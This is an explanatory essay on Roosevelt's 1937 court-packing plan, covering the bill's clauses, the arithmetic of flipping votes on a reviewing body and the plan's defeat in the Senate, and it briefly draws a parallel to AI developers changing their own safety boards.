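# The 1937 court-packing plan as a precedent for AI developers that change their own safety boards

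## What did Roosevelt propose in 1937, and what counts as packing a reviewing body?

The court-packing plan was a bill that President Franklin D. Roosevelt sent to Congress on 5 February 1937. It would have let him appoint up to six more justices to the US Supreme Court. The Court then had nine members and had been striking down laws central to his economic programme. The Senate sent the bill back to committee that July, and it never became law. Snopes' *What is ‘Court Packing,’ and What Are the Latest Democratic Proposals About?* (2021) traces the phrase "court packing" to at least the late nineteenth century and describes it as typically derogatory.

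A reviewing body is a court, board or committee with authority to approve, delay or strike down another party's decisions. Packing means changing who sits on such a body, or how many sit, in order to change its rulings. This can happen wherever the party under review has some control over the membership. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now have safety boards, which review decisions such as whether to release a new model. The events of 1937 are useful for studying what packing involves because they took place in public and left a bill, a presidential message and a long Senate report.

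### The size of the Court before 1937

Article III of the Constitution requires "one supreme Court" but leaves Congress to set the number of justices by ordinary law. *Congressional Control over the Supreme Court* (Lampe, 2023), a legal analysis for Congress, identifies one firm limit on this power, which protects sitting justices. Federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", in practice for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, so a law abolishing an occupied seat would probably be unconstitutional. Congress has therefore let cuts to the Court take effect only as justices died or retired. The constitutional text has no similar restriction on adding seats.

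Congress changed the number of Supreme Court justices seven times between 1801 and 1869, and each change has both a practical and a political explanation. For most of the nineteenth century, the justices also travelled to hold trials in regional circuits, and the size of the Court tended to follow the number of circuits, which grew as new states joined the Union.

| Year | New size | Practical motive | Political motive |
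|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 5, from the next vacancy | Justices no longer had to hold circuit trials | To deny the incoming president, Thomas Jefferson, an appointment |
| 1802 | 6 | Circuit duty returned | To give Jefferson that appointment back |
| 1807 | 7 | A new circuit for Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee | Jefferson's party held Congress and trusted him with the seat |
| 1837 | 9 | Two new circuits for a growing country | Democrats trusted Andrew Jackson; most circuits would cover slaveholding territory |
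| 1863 | 10 | A circuit for the Pacific coast | To give Abraham Lincoln a pro-Union, anti-slavery justice |
| 1866 | 7, as seats fell vacant | A smaller court with an odd number of members | To deny Andrew Johnson, an opponent of Reconstruction, any appointments |
| 1869 | 9 | A workable, odd number | A Republican Congress trusted Ulysses Grant |

Congress repealed the 1801 law before a vacancy arose, so the law never reduced the Court to five members. The 1866 law had reduced the Court only to eight members by 1869, when Congress set the number at nine, and it has not changed since.

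The reasons for earlier changes to the Supreme Court's size were already in dispute in 1937. Robert Jackson, then an assistant attorney general, told Congress that earlier legislators had changed the size to stop the Court drifting too far from the elected branches. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937), which recommended rejecting Roosevelt's bill, answered that all but one of the changes after John Adams's presidency had been purely administrative. The Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court (2021), which President Joe Biden set up, found a mix of institutional and political concerns in the early changes and noted that many accounts treat those of the 1860s as mainly political. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Packing* quotes a scholar who sees partisan or ideological aims in every change.

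The commission's mixed reading fits the dates best. New circuits explain why Congress wanted two more justices in 1837, but not why it acted on Jackson's last day as president, with immediate effect, so that he could make both nominations. The Senate committee's narrower claim, that nobody before Roosevelt had so openly proposed enlarging the Court to alter its decisions, is easier to defend.

### The rulings that provoked the plan

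Roosevelt took office in March 1933, during the Great Depression, and began the programme of relief, recovery and reform that became known as the New Deal. He appointed no Supreme Court justices in his first term. EBSCO's *Supreme Court-Packing Fight*, an encyclopedia article, sorts the nine justices he faced into four firm conservatives (James McReynolds, George Sutherland, Willis Van Devanter and Pierce Butler), three liberals (Louis Brandeis, Benjamin Cardozo and Harlan Stone), and two Republicans who fell between those groups (Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Owen Roberts).

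The historian William Leuchtenburg writes in *The Origins of Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Court-Packing" Plan* (1966) that the administration put off constitutional tests of its laws for as long as it could. The Court first ruled on one in January 1935. It struck down the "hot oil" provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act, which dealt with oil produced above state quotas, by eight votes to one. The White House took that calmly, since Congress could mend the defects. It was far more worried about a group of cases on whether creditors could demand payment in gold, where defeat would have raised the national debt by nearly $70 billion. At a cabinet meeting on 11 January, before the Court had decided any of those cases, Attorney General Homer Cummings said that if the government lost, Congress should immediately add enough justices to produce a favourable majority. The government won, five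 to four, and the administration set the idea aside.

In May 1935 Roberts joined the four conservatives in another five-to-four decision, striking down a pension law for railway workers. On 27 May the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt in three cases. It struck down the Recovery Act, which was central to his industrial policy, and a law relieving farm mortgages, and it held that the president could remove members of independent commissions only as Congress provided. In early 1936 a six-to-three majority struck down the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which paid farmers to produce less. That spring the Court rejected a coal industry law and a municipal bankruptcy law. On 1 June it struck down New York's minimum wage for women by five to four, which angered even some Republicans. After this ruling and the coal decision, it seemed to Roosevelt that neither the states nor the federal government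 could regulate wages.

The Supreme Court sometimes ruled for the government, as in February 1936, when it upheld the Tennessee Valley Authority's sale of electric power by eight to one. But lower courts were also blocking New Deal laws. *The Judicial Reforms of 1937* (Cushman, 2020) counts 1,898 suits to block the tax that financed the farm programme, and judges granted injunctions or restraining orders in 1,600 of them. Opponents of the coal law brought 130 suits and won temporary injunctions in 121, and in effect the law never came into force. This helps to explain why the 1937 bill covered every federal court, although the fight over it was always about the Supreme Court.

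### The bill, clause by clause

Roosevelt's *Message to Congress on the Reorganization of the Judicial Branch of the Government* (1937) included the full draft bill. Section 1(a) applied to any sitting judge who had reached seventy, had held a federal judge's commission for at least ten years, and had then let six months pass without resigning or retiring. For each such judge, the president would nominate one additional judge to the same court, subject to the Senate's consent. If the older judge died, resigned or retired before the nomination, the seat would not be added.

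The six months had already passed for justices who had met both thresholds years earlier, so their only grace period would have been the thirty days between enactment and the law taking effect under section 6.

Section 1(b) made each increase permanent and set ceilings: fifty new judges in all, fifteen members on the Supreme Court, two extra members on each court of appeals and on certain specialised courts, and at most twice as many judges in any trial district. Section 1(c) set the Supreme Court's quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count, at two-thirds of the membership, or six of nine and ten of fifteen. That clause has had little attention, but it could have stopped an enlarged Court from deciding anything. Six new justices and three existing supporters make nine, one short of a quorum if the other six stayed away.

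The remaining clauses were mostly administrative. Section 1(d) excluded any office that Congress had already marked for abolition at the next vacancy. Section 2 let the chief justice send newly appointed judges to courts with a backlog, a power the Senate committee feared someone might use to choose judges for particular cases. Section 3 created a "Proctor", paid $10,000 a year, to monitor the courts' workload. Sections 4 and 5 provided $100,000 in funding and defined terms used in the bill.

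Six of the nine justices were over seventy when Roosevelt proposed the bill, so it could have enlarged the Court to fifteen. The age rule was neutral in form, applying to Brandeis, who at eighty was among the Court's leading liberals, as well as to Roosevelt's opponents. Its effect was less neutral, because each justice over seventy gave Roosevelt an appointment whether that justice stayed or left. He would have named six of fifteen justices if all six had stayed, and six of nine if they had all left.

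The committee also found that an eighty-year-old judge with nine years' service would not trigger an additional appointment, while someone appointed at sixty-nine with no earlier judicial service could serve until nearly eighty without triggering one. The Court's size would depend on whether its oldest members chose to retire. When Van Devanter retired in June 1937, the maximum possible size fell from fifteen to fourteen, which made a seven-to-seven tie possible.

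### The stated reason and the real one

Roosevelt's message presented the bill as a cure for delay. The Supreme Court, he wrote, had declined to hear 717 of 867 petitions in the previous year, and had accepted only 108 of the 803 that came from private litigants. Of 237 life-tenured federal judges, twenty-five were over seventy, and he argued that older judges tended to stop examining changed conditions. A letter from Cummings added that the caseload per district judge had grown by nearly half since 1913. (The figures enclosed with the letter suggest more, a rise from 276 cases to 484.)

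Some courts had a real backlog, but the bill was poorly suited to reducing it because it would add seats where judges were old rather than where cases were piling up. Only ten of the judges over seventy sat in the eighty-four district courts, and the committee reported that the courts with the oldest judges had the best records for disposing of cases. Roosevelt had asked for fifty new judges, while Time reported that the Judicial Conference, a body of senior federal judges, saw a need for sixteen, all in the lower courts. By Roosevelt's own figures, district judges closed slightly more cases in 1936 than litigants filed.

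The age rule had some precedent. Attorneys general had recommended something similar for the lower courts every year from 1913 to 1916, and McReynolds, who by 1937 was the most rigid of the conservative justices, had once advocated a version of it. This precedent was part of the rule's appeal, and the rule let Roosevelt talk about efficiency without attacking anyone by name.

He soon dropped that argument. In a radio address on 9 March he accused the Court of acting as a policy-making body and said the country must act to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself". The Senate Judiciary Committee took this as an open admission that the object was to change decisions. It also argued that nobody trying to fix a shortage of judges would cancel a new seat if the older judge left, as one clause of the plan did. Cushman similarly writes that a run of unfavourable rulings persuaded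 Roosevelt and some of his advisers to seek new justices who would be "dependable" supporters of the programme.

### The alternatives Roosevelt passed over

Enlarging the Court was one of many options, and for much of 1935 Roosevelt preferred a constitutional amendment. He considered one that would widen Congress's power over interstate commerce. In November 1935 he described another to his interior secretary, Harold Ickes, that would let Congress validate a law the Court had found unconstitutional by re-enacting it. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and even sympathetic senators doubted they could get two-thirds of Congress. By early 1937, challenges to the Social Security Act and the main labour relations law were on their way to the Court, and the time an amendment would take was a strong reason against one.

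Senator George Norris of Nebraska first wanted to require a vote of at least seven to two for the Court to invalidate a law, and later a unanimous vote. Justice Department lawyers also studied whether Congress could take constitutional cases away from the Court, and found objections each time. Roosevelt could also have waited for vacancies. The justices were old and two of them had talked of retiring, but Leuchtenburg notes that such talk deserved little weight, and Roosevelt joked to his cabinet that McReynolds would still be on the bench at 105.

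Roosevelt was also fond of a British analogy. Ickes recorded him describing how a prime minister had got a bill through the House of Lords by threatening to create several hundred new peers. Roosevelt had the wrong prime minister and the wrong bill, as Leuchtenburg points out, but he concluded that a credible threat to enlarge a body may be enough. After nearly two years of study, the Justice Department advised that enlargement was the only method that was both quick and certainly constitutional.

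### Six ways to change a reviewing body

The bill and the rejected options cover most of what anyone can do to a reviewing body without persuading its members. There are six such methods.

Roosevelt's 1937 plan would have changed the size of the Court. A second way to influence a reviewing body is to choose who fills its seats, which requires no change in their number. A third is to control how long members stay, through removal, term lengths, or softer methods such as a generous pension for those who leave. The unanimous ruling of May 1935 on independent commissions concerned this third method, and the justices' life tenure is the strongest protection against it.

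The quorum is the number of members who must take part in a decision, and the voting rule sets how many must agree. Senator William Borah proposed in 1923 that the Court need seven justices to hold a statute unconstitutional, but Congress has never imposed a voting rule on the Court. A body's mandate covers which questions it may decide and whether its decisions are binding. Congress narrowed the Court's jurisdiction after the Civil War to keep it from ruling on some Reconstruction policies, and a power to override the Court's rulings would also change its mandate.

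The last method is to abolish the body. Congress cannot plausibly do this to the Supreme Court, but in 1802 it abolished a set of new circuit courts whose judges supposedly had life tenure, and the Supreme Court let the law stand. Chief Justice John Marshall later wrote with some irony of the distinction between "removing the Judge from the office, and removing the office from the Judge".

Strictly speaking, only changes to a body's size, appointments or removals count as packing, because only they alter who sits on it or how many members it has. Other methods can produce the same result, though, and someone blocked from using one may try another.

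### The arithmetic of flipping a vote

Suppose a body decides by simple majority and has just ruled against the party it reviews, with *a* votes against and *f* in favour. The party then adds *n* members who will always vote its way. It wins when *f* + *n* is greater than *a*, so it needs at least *a* − *f* + 1 new members. Two additions turn a five-to-four loss into a six-to-five win, and four turn a six-to-three loss into a seven-to-six win. The bill that Snopes explained in 2021 would also have added four members, expanding the Supreme Court from nine justices to thirteen.

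Replacing an opponent is twice as efficient as adding a supporter, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The party needs more than (*a* − *f*)/2 replacements, so two are enough to reverse a six-to-three loss. The calculations for the decisions of 1935 and 1936 are as follows.

| Law struck down | Vote | Additions to flip it | Replacements to flip it | Result with six additions | Result if seven votes were needed to strike down a law |
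|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway pensions | 5–4 | 2 | 1 | 10–5 win | Law stands |
| Farm programme | 6–3 | 4 | 2 | 9–6 win | Law stands |
| "Hot oil" rules | 8–1 | 8 | 4 | 8–7 loss | Law falls |
| Industrial recovery | 9–0 | 10 | 5 | 9–6 loss | Law falls |

Six more justices would have been enough to overturn any ruling with at least two dissenters. They would not have saved the Recovery Act, which the Court struck down unanimously, unless a sitting justice changed his vote. Observers saw this at the time. After the unanimous decisions of May 1935, the columnist Raymond Clapper wrote that packing the Court had become ridiculous to think of. The idea became attractive again in 1936, when the administration lost cases by divided votes. In January of that year, Representative Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota introduced a bill to add just two justices. Two were enough to reverse the five-to-four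 decisions but too few to save the farm programme, unless a justice who had voted against it retired.

The last column shows that changing the voting rule can have the same effect as adding members. In the two closest cases in the table, Norris's seven-to-two rule would have given Roosevelt the same result as six extra justices.

Leaving a seat empty can also change the outcome. If one member of a five-to-four majority leaves and nobody fills the place, the vote is four to four. On the Supreme Court, a tie leaves the lower court's ruling in force, so the party that won there wins the case. If two members of the majority leave, the former minority wins four to three. The 1866 law also left seats unfilled, although its aim was to keep a president's nominees off the Court.

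Under a quorum rule, absences can stop a reviewing body from acting. On a nine-member body with a quorum of six, four absences stop all business; with a quorum of eight, two are enough. This amounts to approval if the party under review may go ahead unless the body objects, and to refusal if the party needs permission first. Lowering a quorum carries a different risk, since a few friendly members may then be able to decide for everyone.

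These calculations assume that new members will vote as the appointing side expects and that existing members will not change their votes. But a justice with life tenure can vote against the president's wishes after confirmation without losing the seat, and existing members may change their votes when threatened with enlargement, as members of the House of Lords did.

### Telling packing from ordinary renewal

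The membership of every reviewing body eventually changes, usually for innocent reasons. Whether a change counts as packing depends on its purpose. People seldom state that purpose as plainly as Roosevelt did in March 1937, so an observer usually has to infer it, and three signs help.

A change to a reviewing body deserves more suspicion if it comes soon after a ruling against the party under review than if it was fixed in advance. It also matters whether the losing party chooses the new members, alone or with allies, or whether someone independent does. Finally, counting votes can help show whether the change is large enough to alter the result of a case that the body has just decided or is about to decide.

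The 1937 bill shows all three. It followed two years of defeats at the Court, Roosevelt would have nominated every new justice to a Senate that his own party dominated, and six new votes were more than enough to decide the cases then on their way. Jefferson's extra justice in 1807 shows only control. Jefferson disliked John Marshall's Court and might have tried to swamp it, but he added only one member, for a new circuit.

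Grant's appointments are harder to classify. On 7 February 1870, the Court held the Legal Tender Act, a law on paper money, invalid. The same day, Grant nominated two justices whose votes later reversed the ruling. Control and effect are both present and the timing looks damning, but both seats were open before the decision. Congress had created one in April 1869, and a resignation had opened the other. Grant had tried to fill both in December, but the Senate rejected one nominee and the other died within days of confirmation. The Senate Judiciary Committee acquitted Grant of packing. That seems right about the seats, but it doesn't settle what he hoped the two justices would do.

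Ordinary renewal tends to follow a standing rule that applies to friends and opponents alike and stays in force after the current dispute ends. The committee suggested that such a rule for the Court might be a constitutional amendment setting fixed terms or a compulsory retirement age. It contrasted this with Roosevelt's bill, which would expand the Court to fifteen justices once and then let its membership age again. Delaying the start of a new rule also helps, because the people who write it cannot be sure whom it will favour.

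People can agree that the 1937 bill was packing and still disagree about whether it was justified. Roosevelt's supporters said that a reactionary majority was defying the voters and that the bill would "unpack" the Court. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that even if the Court had erred, a later Congress could use the same method for opposite ends. The two sides were disputing whether a reviewing body deserves to be overruled, and by whom.

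### What an AI safety board is

A safety board, whatever a company calls it, is any body inside or attached to an AI developer that reviews the developer's safety decisions. Its members may be company directors, outside trustees or appointed experts. It usually considers whether a new model is safe enough to release and on what conditions, though some boards only advise and others choose the people who decide. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt a release. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. An order to hold back a model is the closest equivalent to the rulings of 1935 and 1936, because it can cost the developer money and set it back against its competitors. All six levers exist here too, but their rules are in charters, bylaws and agreements that the developer may have written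 itself. Those documents also determine whether a release goes ahead when the board has too few members to vote.

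## How did the Senate delay and defeat the plan?

Roosevelt needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress to enlarge the Supreme Court, and Democrats had far more than that in both. Cushman (2013), in *The Court-Packing Plan as Symptom, Casualty, and Cause of Gridlock*, counts 75 Democrats among the 96 senators. HistoryNet gives 76 Democrats and 16 Republicans, which leaves four seats for smaller parties and independents. Even on the lower count, the bill could have passed the Senate with 26 Democrats voting against it.

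Neither house ever voted on passing the bill. Between 5 February and 22 July 1937, a series of legislators who each controlled some stage of the process slowed or stopped it, and most of them were Democrats.

### Sumners keeps the bill out of the House

A bill normally goes first to a committee, and it usually dies there if the committee never sends ("reports") it to the full chamber. In the House of Representatives, the court bill fell under the Judiciary Committee, chaired by Hatton Sumners, a Texas Democrat. Roosevelt briefed congressional leaders only at the last minute, and on the drive back to the Capitol, Sumners told his colleagues, "Boys, here's where I cash in my chips." Within days he had a comfortable majority of his committee against the bill.

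The House had two ways to take a bill from a committee. A majority of its members, 218, could sign a discharge petition, or two-thirds of those voting could suspend the rules. The Democratic leaders, Speaker William Bankhead and Majority Leader Sam Rayburn, refused to try either. They expected that forcing the bill out of committee would cause enough ill will to defeat it on final passage, and that the quarrel would also hurt its chances in the Senate. Bankhead also deeply resented having had no part in drawing up the plan.

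After considerable effort, congressional leaders persuaded Roosevelt to let the Senate consider the plan first, and they announced this on 18 February. The change delayed the plan by nearly two weeks and sent it to a less friendly chamber. Senators served six-year terms and were more independent than representatives, who faced re-election every two years and depended more on the president's goodwill. Roosevelt tried to win over individual senators by using his control of federal jobs, but mostly failed.

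### A pension for justices who left

Sumners wanted to end the deadlock between Roosevelt and the Court by offering justices a secure income if they left. He believed that two of the conservatives, Willis Van Devanter and George Sutherland, would then go. Justices could leave only by resigning, and since they were then no longer judges, Congress could cut their pensions. Lower-court judges over seventy with ten years' service could retire instead. They legally remained judges, so the Constitution barred Congress from reducing their pay.

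Sumners's bill extended the same right to the justices. He rushed it through the House, and the Senate passed it by 76 to 4 on 26 February, according to *75th Congress > Senate > Vote 15* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. It was law by 1 March. Voteview describes this law as the legislative outcome of the court-packing plan, but the dates suggest it was a rival measure. It passed before the Senate had held any hearings on Roosevelt's bill, and Sumners was the chief opponent of Roosevelt's bill in the House.

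### Ashurst's unhurried hearings

The Senate also sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, chaired by Henry Ashurst, an Arizona Democrat who publicly supported the plan but privately disliked it. Ashurst was proud of his reputation for changing sides. When a constituent later praised his "heroic stand" on the court bill, he wrote back to ask which stand the constituent meant.

A chairman could delay a bill by letting its hearings run long. The White House asked Ashurst to limit the hearings to two weeks for each side, but he and his colleagues refused. The leadership had scheduled the hearings to begin on 8 March, and on 10 March Attorney General Homer Cummings set out the administration's case on court delays. His best evidence came from the lower courts. According to his statement (Department of Justice, 1937), 1,593 private civil cases were pending in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania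 at the end of January. Of these, 1,277 had been on the docket for more than a year and 420 for more than seven years.

Edward Corwin, a Princeton constitutional scholar whose age-based formula Roosevelt had adopted, testified for three hours on 17 March as the administration's main expert. Princeton University describes his appearance as a disaster.

Opposing senators questioned the administration's witnesses so thoroughly that the questions took as much time as the testimony. After two weeks the committee had heard fewer than half of the witnesses, and the opponents politely suggested that the administration take longer. Tommy Corcoran, one of the Roosevelt advisers managing the bill, suspected that they were deliberately dragging out the hearings and decided to call no more witnesses. But the opponents then called about seventy of their own, and nobody could persuade Ashurst to limit their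 testimony. The hearings lasted until 23 April.

The delay was meant both to give opponents more time to organise and to push the bill late into the session, when a filibuster worked best. Senators filibustered by continuing to debate in order to prevent a vote. A filibuster in April or May usually petered out. By late July, Washington was hot, everyone wanted to go home, and senators who preferred not to take a position could vote to adjourn for the year. The administration had sent the bill to Congress in early February to avoid this danger. On 1 August, after the bill's defeat, Cummings listed in his diary eleven factors that had weakened the administration's position, and put the committee's long delay first.

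### Wheeler and the chief justice's letter

The sixteen Republicans could not have stopped the bill by themselves, even with a filibuster. The Senate could end debate with a two-thirds vote, called cloture, so opponents needed at least thirty-three senators to keep a filibuster going. More than half of those had to come from outside the Republican Party. Burton Wheeler, a Democrat from Montana, led the opposition, which made it hard for the White House to present the fight as partisan.

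By late February an opposition Democrat had told the Republican William Borah that forty-two senators were against the bill. On 2 April Frederick Van Nuys, an Indiana Democrat on the committee, said his side could count absolutely on the same number of votes. This was nine more than opponents needed to sustain a filibuster, but seven short of a Senate majority.

Wheeler opened the opposition's case on 22 March by reading the committee a letter from Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. In the message that accompanied the bill, Roosevelt had claimed that "the sheer necessity of keeping up with its business" made the Court turn away 87 percent of the cases private litigants brought to it. *Judicial Procedures Reform Bill of 1937* (2019), an online encyclopedia article, quotes Hughes's reply that there was no congestion on the Court's calendar. When the justices recessed on 15 March, they had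 already heard argument in cases they had agreed to review only four weeks before. He added that more justices would make the Court slower, because more people would have to hear each case, discuss it and be convinced.

Hughes had consulted only two colleagues, Van Devanter and Louis Brandeis, but they came from opposite wings of the Court. The same three justices had appeared before the Judiciary Committee in 1935 to oppose a bill giving the government a direct appeal to the Supreme Court whenever a lower court blocked a federal law. As Cushman recounts in *The Judicial Reforms of 1937*, Hughes told senators then that the Court had recently granted review in important cases within one to four weeks of a request. He said later delays came from the government's requests for more time to prepare.

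The letter answered the claim about the Supreme Court well. Roosevelt's 87 percent measured how many requests the justices refused, not how long they took. Hughes had explained in 1935 that the Court should hear only cases raising very important questions of law, and a court that chooses its cases on that basis will refuse most of them however many members it has. But the letter did not address Cummings's figures on the district courts, where some litigants had waited seven years. It also came thirteen days after Roosevelt's radio address of 9 March, in which he had shifted his argument from efficiency to the Court's decisions. Hughes's figures mainly hurt Roosevelt's credibility, since senators could now see that his original reason for adding justices had been weak.

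### A vacancy and a committee vote on the same day

On 18 May Van Devanter announced that he would retire at the end of the Court's term, as Sumners had expected. Roosevelt could now make his first appointment to the Court, replacing one of his firmest opponents, and the only new law this had required was the one on pensions. Sutherland also retired, in January 1938.

The Senate Judiciary Committee voted ten to eight later that day to recommend that the bill not pass. Seven of the ten were Democrats. The committee also rejected several compromises from Roosevelt's allies by a similar margin.

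Opponents were also gaining on the Senate floor. On 22 April, Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, the Democratic majority leader, knew of at least forty-five senators committed against the bill. By early May the opposition believed it had an absolute majority, and five more counts that month gave the same result. Roosevelt had a vacancy to fill, and the Court had begun to uphold New Deal laws. HistoryNet suggests he could have declared victory and withdrawn the bill, but he continued to pursue it.

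The committee then took nearly four more weeks to file its report. It did so on 14 June, more than four months after Roosevelt sent the bill to Congress.

### The committee's argument

The Senate Judiciary Committee gave six reasons for rejecting the bill. The first was that the bill would not achieve its stated aims. In his message of 5 February, Roosevelt had complained at length about lower courts blocking federal laws and reaching conflicting decisions, but the committee pointed out that the bill contained no provision on either problem.

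The Senate Judiciary Committee's main objection was that the bill "applies force to the judiciary". It argued that a justice over seventy would have to either leave under pressure or stay and see a new colleague's vote cancel his own whenever the two disagreed. Either way, the president would be influencing decisions that the Constitution had put beyond his reach. The framers had protected judges' tenure and pay to prevent such pressure on individual judges, and the committee saw the bill as a way to apply it to six at once.

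Opponents also argued that the Constitution already provided remedies. The people could amend it if the Court had misread it, and Congress could impeach a judge who had abused the office. Supporters of the bill said that both routes were slow and uncertain. The committee replied that the people had made impeachment difficult on purpose, and that officials who owed their powers to the Constitution should not look for an easier way. It made a similar argument about amendments, saying that a president who could choose enough new justices could change what the Constitution meant without ratification by the states.

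The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that even if the justices had put their own will in place of Congress's, waiting for an "orderly but inevitable change of personnel" was better than adding new members to outvote them. Workers might have welcomed a Court that would uphold minimum wages and limits on hours, but the committee warned them that another administration could use the same procedure to cut wages and lengthen hours.

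This was the committee's most durable argument, because it applies whichever side controls the appointments. Its answer on timing was less satisfactory. The committee called delay in passing laws "not a heavy price", but those harmed by the delay included workers and farmers who had lost the protection of those laws during a depression, and Congress could not know when the next justice would leave. Van Devanter's announcement had made waiting look easier than it would have in February.

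The committee ended by asking the Senate to reject the bill so firmly that nobody would propose anything like it again. It could not reject the bill on its own authority. Sumners had kept the bill from reaching the House, but the senators had sent theirs to the floor with a recommendation against it, so the majority leader could still call it up for debate.

### Robinson's substitute

From mid-April, some of Roosevelt's advisers, including Corcoran and Robert Jackson, recommended postponing the bill until the next session. Robinson disagreed, fearing that its supporters would lose interest. Time's *Robinson's Compromise* reports that Roosevelt gave him the job of finding a version that could pass. The version he chose, modelled on a proposal by Senators Carl Hatch of New Mexico and Marvel Logan of Kentucky, became public on 1 July. Robinson offered it in place of the original bill on 6 July,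 and the Congressional Record (1937) printed the full text.

| | Original bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers an extra appointment to the Supreme Court | A justice over 70 with ten years' service as a federal judge | A justice aged 75 or more |
| Pace | All at once | No more than one a calendar year |
| Largest possible Court | 15 | 15 |
| What happens when the older justice leaves | The Court stays at its larger size | The seat lapses, unless the Court needs it to keep nine members under 75 |
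| Extra judges on other courts | Up to 50, counting any new justices | Up to 20 at any one time |

Robinson's substitute was milder than Roosevelt's bill, which would have enlarged the Court faster and kept it large. Under the substitute, the Court would usually have shrunk again as the oldest justices left, because nobody would have filled their seats. The exception was the chief justice, whose seat would always have been filled.

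It would still have changed the balance of the Court quickly. In July 1937 four sitting justices were at least seventy-five: Brandeis, Hughes, Sutherland and James McReynolds. Roosevelt could have added one justice before the end of the year and another in January 1938, as well as filling Van Devanter's seat. Those three appointments within about six months would have been enough to reverse a decision like the six-to-three ruling against the farm programme. Replacing Van Devanter would have made the vote five to four, and two more friendly justices would have made it six to five in the programme's favour.

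The yearly cap would have slowed Roosevelt's appointments, but one clause limited the Senate's ability to block them by delay. If senators rejected a nominee, delayed confirmation or adjourned before the president could name anyone, he could carry the authority to make that year's appointment into the next year.

A second part of the substitute, unrelated to the number of judges, gave the federal government the right to take part in private lawsuits that challenged federal laws, and to appeal directly to the Supreme Court if it lost. This part was much less controversial than the rest and survived after the rest failed.

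### The filibuster begins

On 6 July, Robinson used the "morning hour", the early part of a day's sitting, to move that the Senate take up the bill. Senate rules barred debate on such a motion during that period, so opponents could not filibuster it. Charles McNary, the Republican leader, asked whether Robinson would adjourn each evening as usual. Robinson would not commit himself to anything "in aid of a threatened filibuster". He also refused to suspend business the next day for a baseball game, though he said senators could attend if they came back when sent for.

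McNary's question about adjourning mattered because Senate rules let a senator speak only twice on the same subject in one "legislative day", which lasted until the Senate adjourned. If the Senate recessed overnight instead, the same legislative day continued the next morning and could go on for weeks. Robinson hoped to use up his opponents' speeches by recessing rather than adjourning. He also stopped senators from interrupting a speaker without permission and threatened all-night sessions.

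No one had enforced these rules for decades, and many senators were angry. The historian Marian McKenna, whom Cushman quotes, thinks Robinson's methods probably lost him votes.

Between forty-two and forty-four senators were ready to speak against the plan, in teams of five that would each hold the floor for twenty-four hours. The opponents had drafted 125 amendments, and about half of the speakers had promised to make two long speeches on each amendment as well as two on the bill. On 13 July Key Pittman of Nevada, a Democrat presiding over the Senate, defied Robinson's orders and ruled that senators could speak twice on every new amendment. That ruling removed most of the benefit of the long legislative day. If twenty-one senators spoke twice on each of the 125 amendments, they would make 5,250 speeches. At two hours each, the shortest length anyone expected, the speeches would fill well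 over a year of continuous debate.

Robinson claimed enough votes to pass the substitute by a narrow majority, which is plausible: if forty-four senators were against him, as many as fifty-two might have been for him. Even fifty-two votes would have been twelve short of the sixty-four he needed to end debate. Some of his supporters were already leaving, and he doubted that the rest would hold through a long filibuster in a heat wave.

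The House was still unfriendly to the plan. Also on 13 July, Sumners told more than three hundred representatives that his committee would not report a court bill even if the Senate passed one, and they gave him a standing ovation.

### Robinson's death and the vote to recommit

Robinson was found dead in his apartment on the morning of 14 July. HistoryNet attributes his death to a heart attack and places it two weeks into the debate, but the start date in the Congressional Record puts it only eight days in. He had been well liked, and many people expected Roosevelt to give him the first vacancy on the Court. Some senators had backed the substitute largely for his sake, and his death released them from that commitment. The next day the opponents announced that they had the votes to recommit the bill (send it back to the Judiciary Committee).

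Vice President John Nance Garner, a Texan who had never liked the plan, negotiated the terms. The opponents were wary of a trick, according to Time's *Requiescat in Committee*. They required that the original bill go back to committee and stay there for the rest of the session. Any new measure had to be an amendment to a minor court bill that the House had already passed, so that Roosevelt's supporters in the House could not turn it back into the bill he wanted. A news column from the time, preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, reported that the opposition senators would write the new measure themselves.

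Roosevelt hoped to keep the settlement quiet and avoid a recorded vote. Alben Barkley of Kentucky, the new majority leader, tried to leave the bill on the Senate's calendar to spare the president some embarrassment, but he had no chance of succeeding. On 22 July Logan, whose proposal was the model for the substitute, moved to send the bill back to committee, and the Senate agreed by 70 to 20. The Senate also overrode Roosevelt's veto of a bill on farm-loan interest rates that day, by 71 to 19, according to Voteview's *75th Congress > Senate > Vote 41*.

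The 70-20 vote to recommit the bill is a poor measure of how many senators thought enlarging the Court was wrong, because many of the seventy had been prepared to support the bill. Little more than a week before the vote, Robinson had been claiming a majority for the substitute. Ashurst and Sherman Minton of Indiana, one of the bill's most prominent supporters, both voted to recommit. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes the vote as the Senate rejecting the plan, which is accurate politically, but the motion was procedural and the two sides had settled the outcome beforehand.

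### What became law in August

The Senate told the committee to prepare a bill on lower-court procedure with no changes to the Supreme Court. *American Supreme Court* (1937), a report in New Zealand's Evening Star, noted the instruction two days later. The resulting bill became law on 24 August. It created no new judgeships, and the Supreme Court kept its nine seats.

The law required courts to notify the attorney general when a private lawsuit put the constitutionality of a federal law in question, and allowed the government to join the case. If a lower court held the law unconstitutional, the government could appeal directly to the Supreme Court. The act also made it easier to send judges temporarily to courts that needed help. Only a panel of three judges, rather than a single district judge, could now issue an injunction blocking a federal law on constitutional grounds. Congress kept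 this requirement until 1976.

In his February message, separately from the draft bill, Roosevelt had recommended two of these changes: notice to the attorney general and a direct appeal in constitutional cases. The three-judge rule addressed another complaint in that message, that lower courts were stopping federal programmes by injunction. Congress had therefore given him a remedy for obstruction in the lower courts, which his own bill had barely addressed, but refused him any power to add justices.

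## Which constraints stopped the plan, and have they stopped others?

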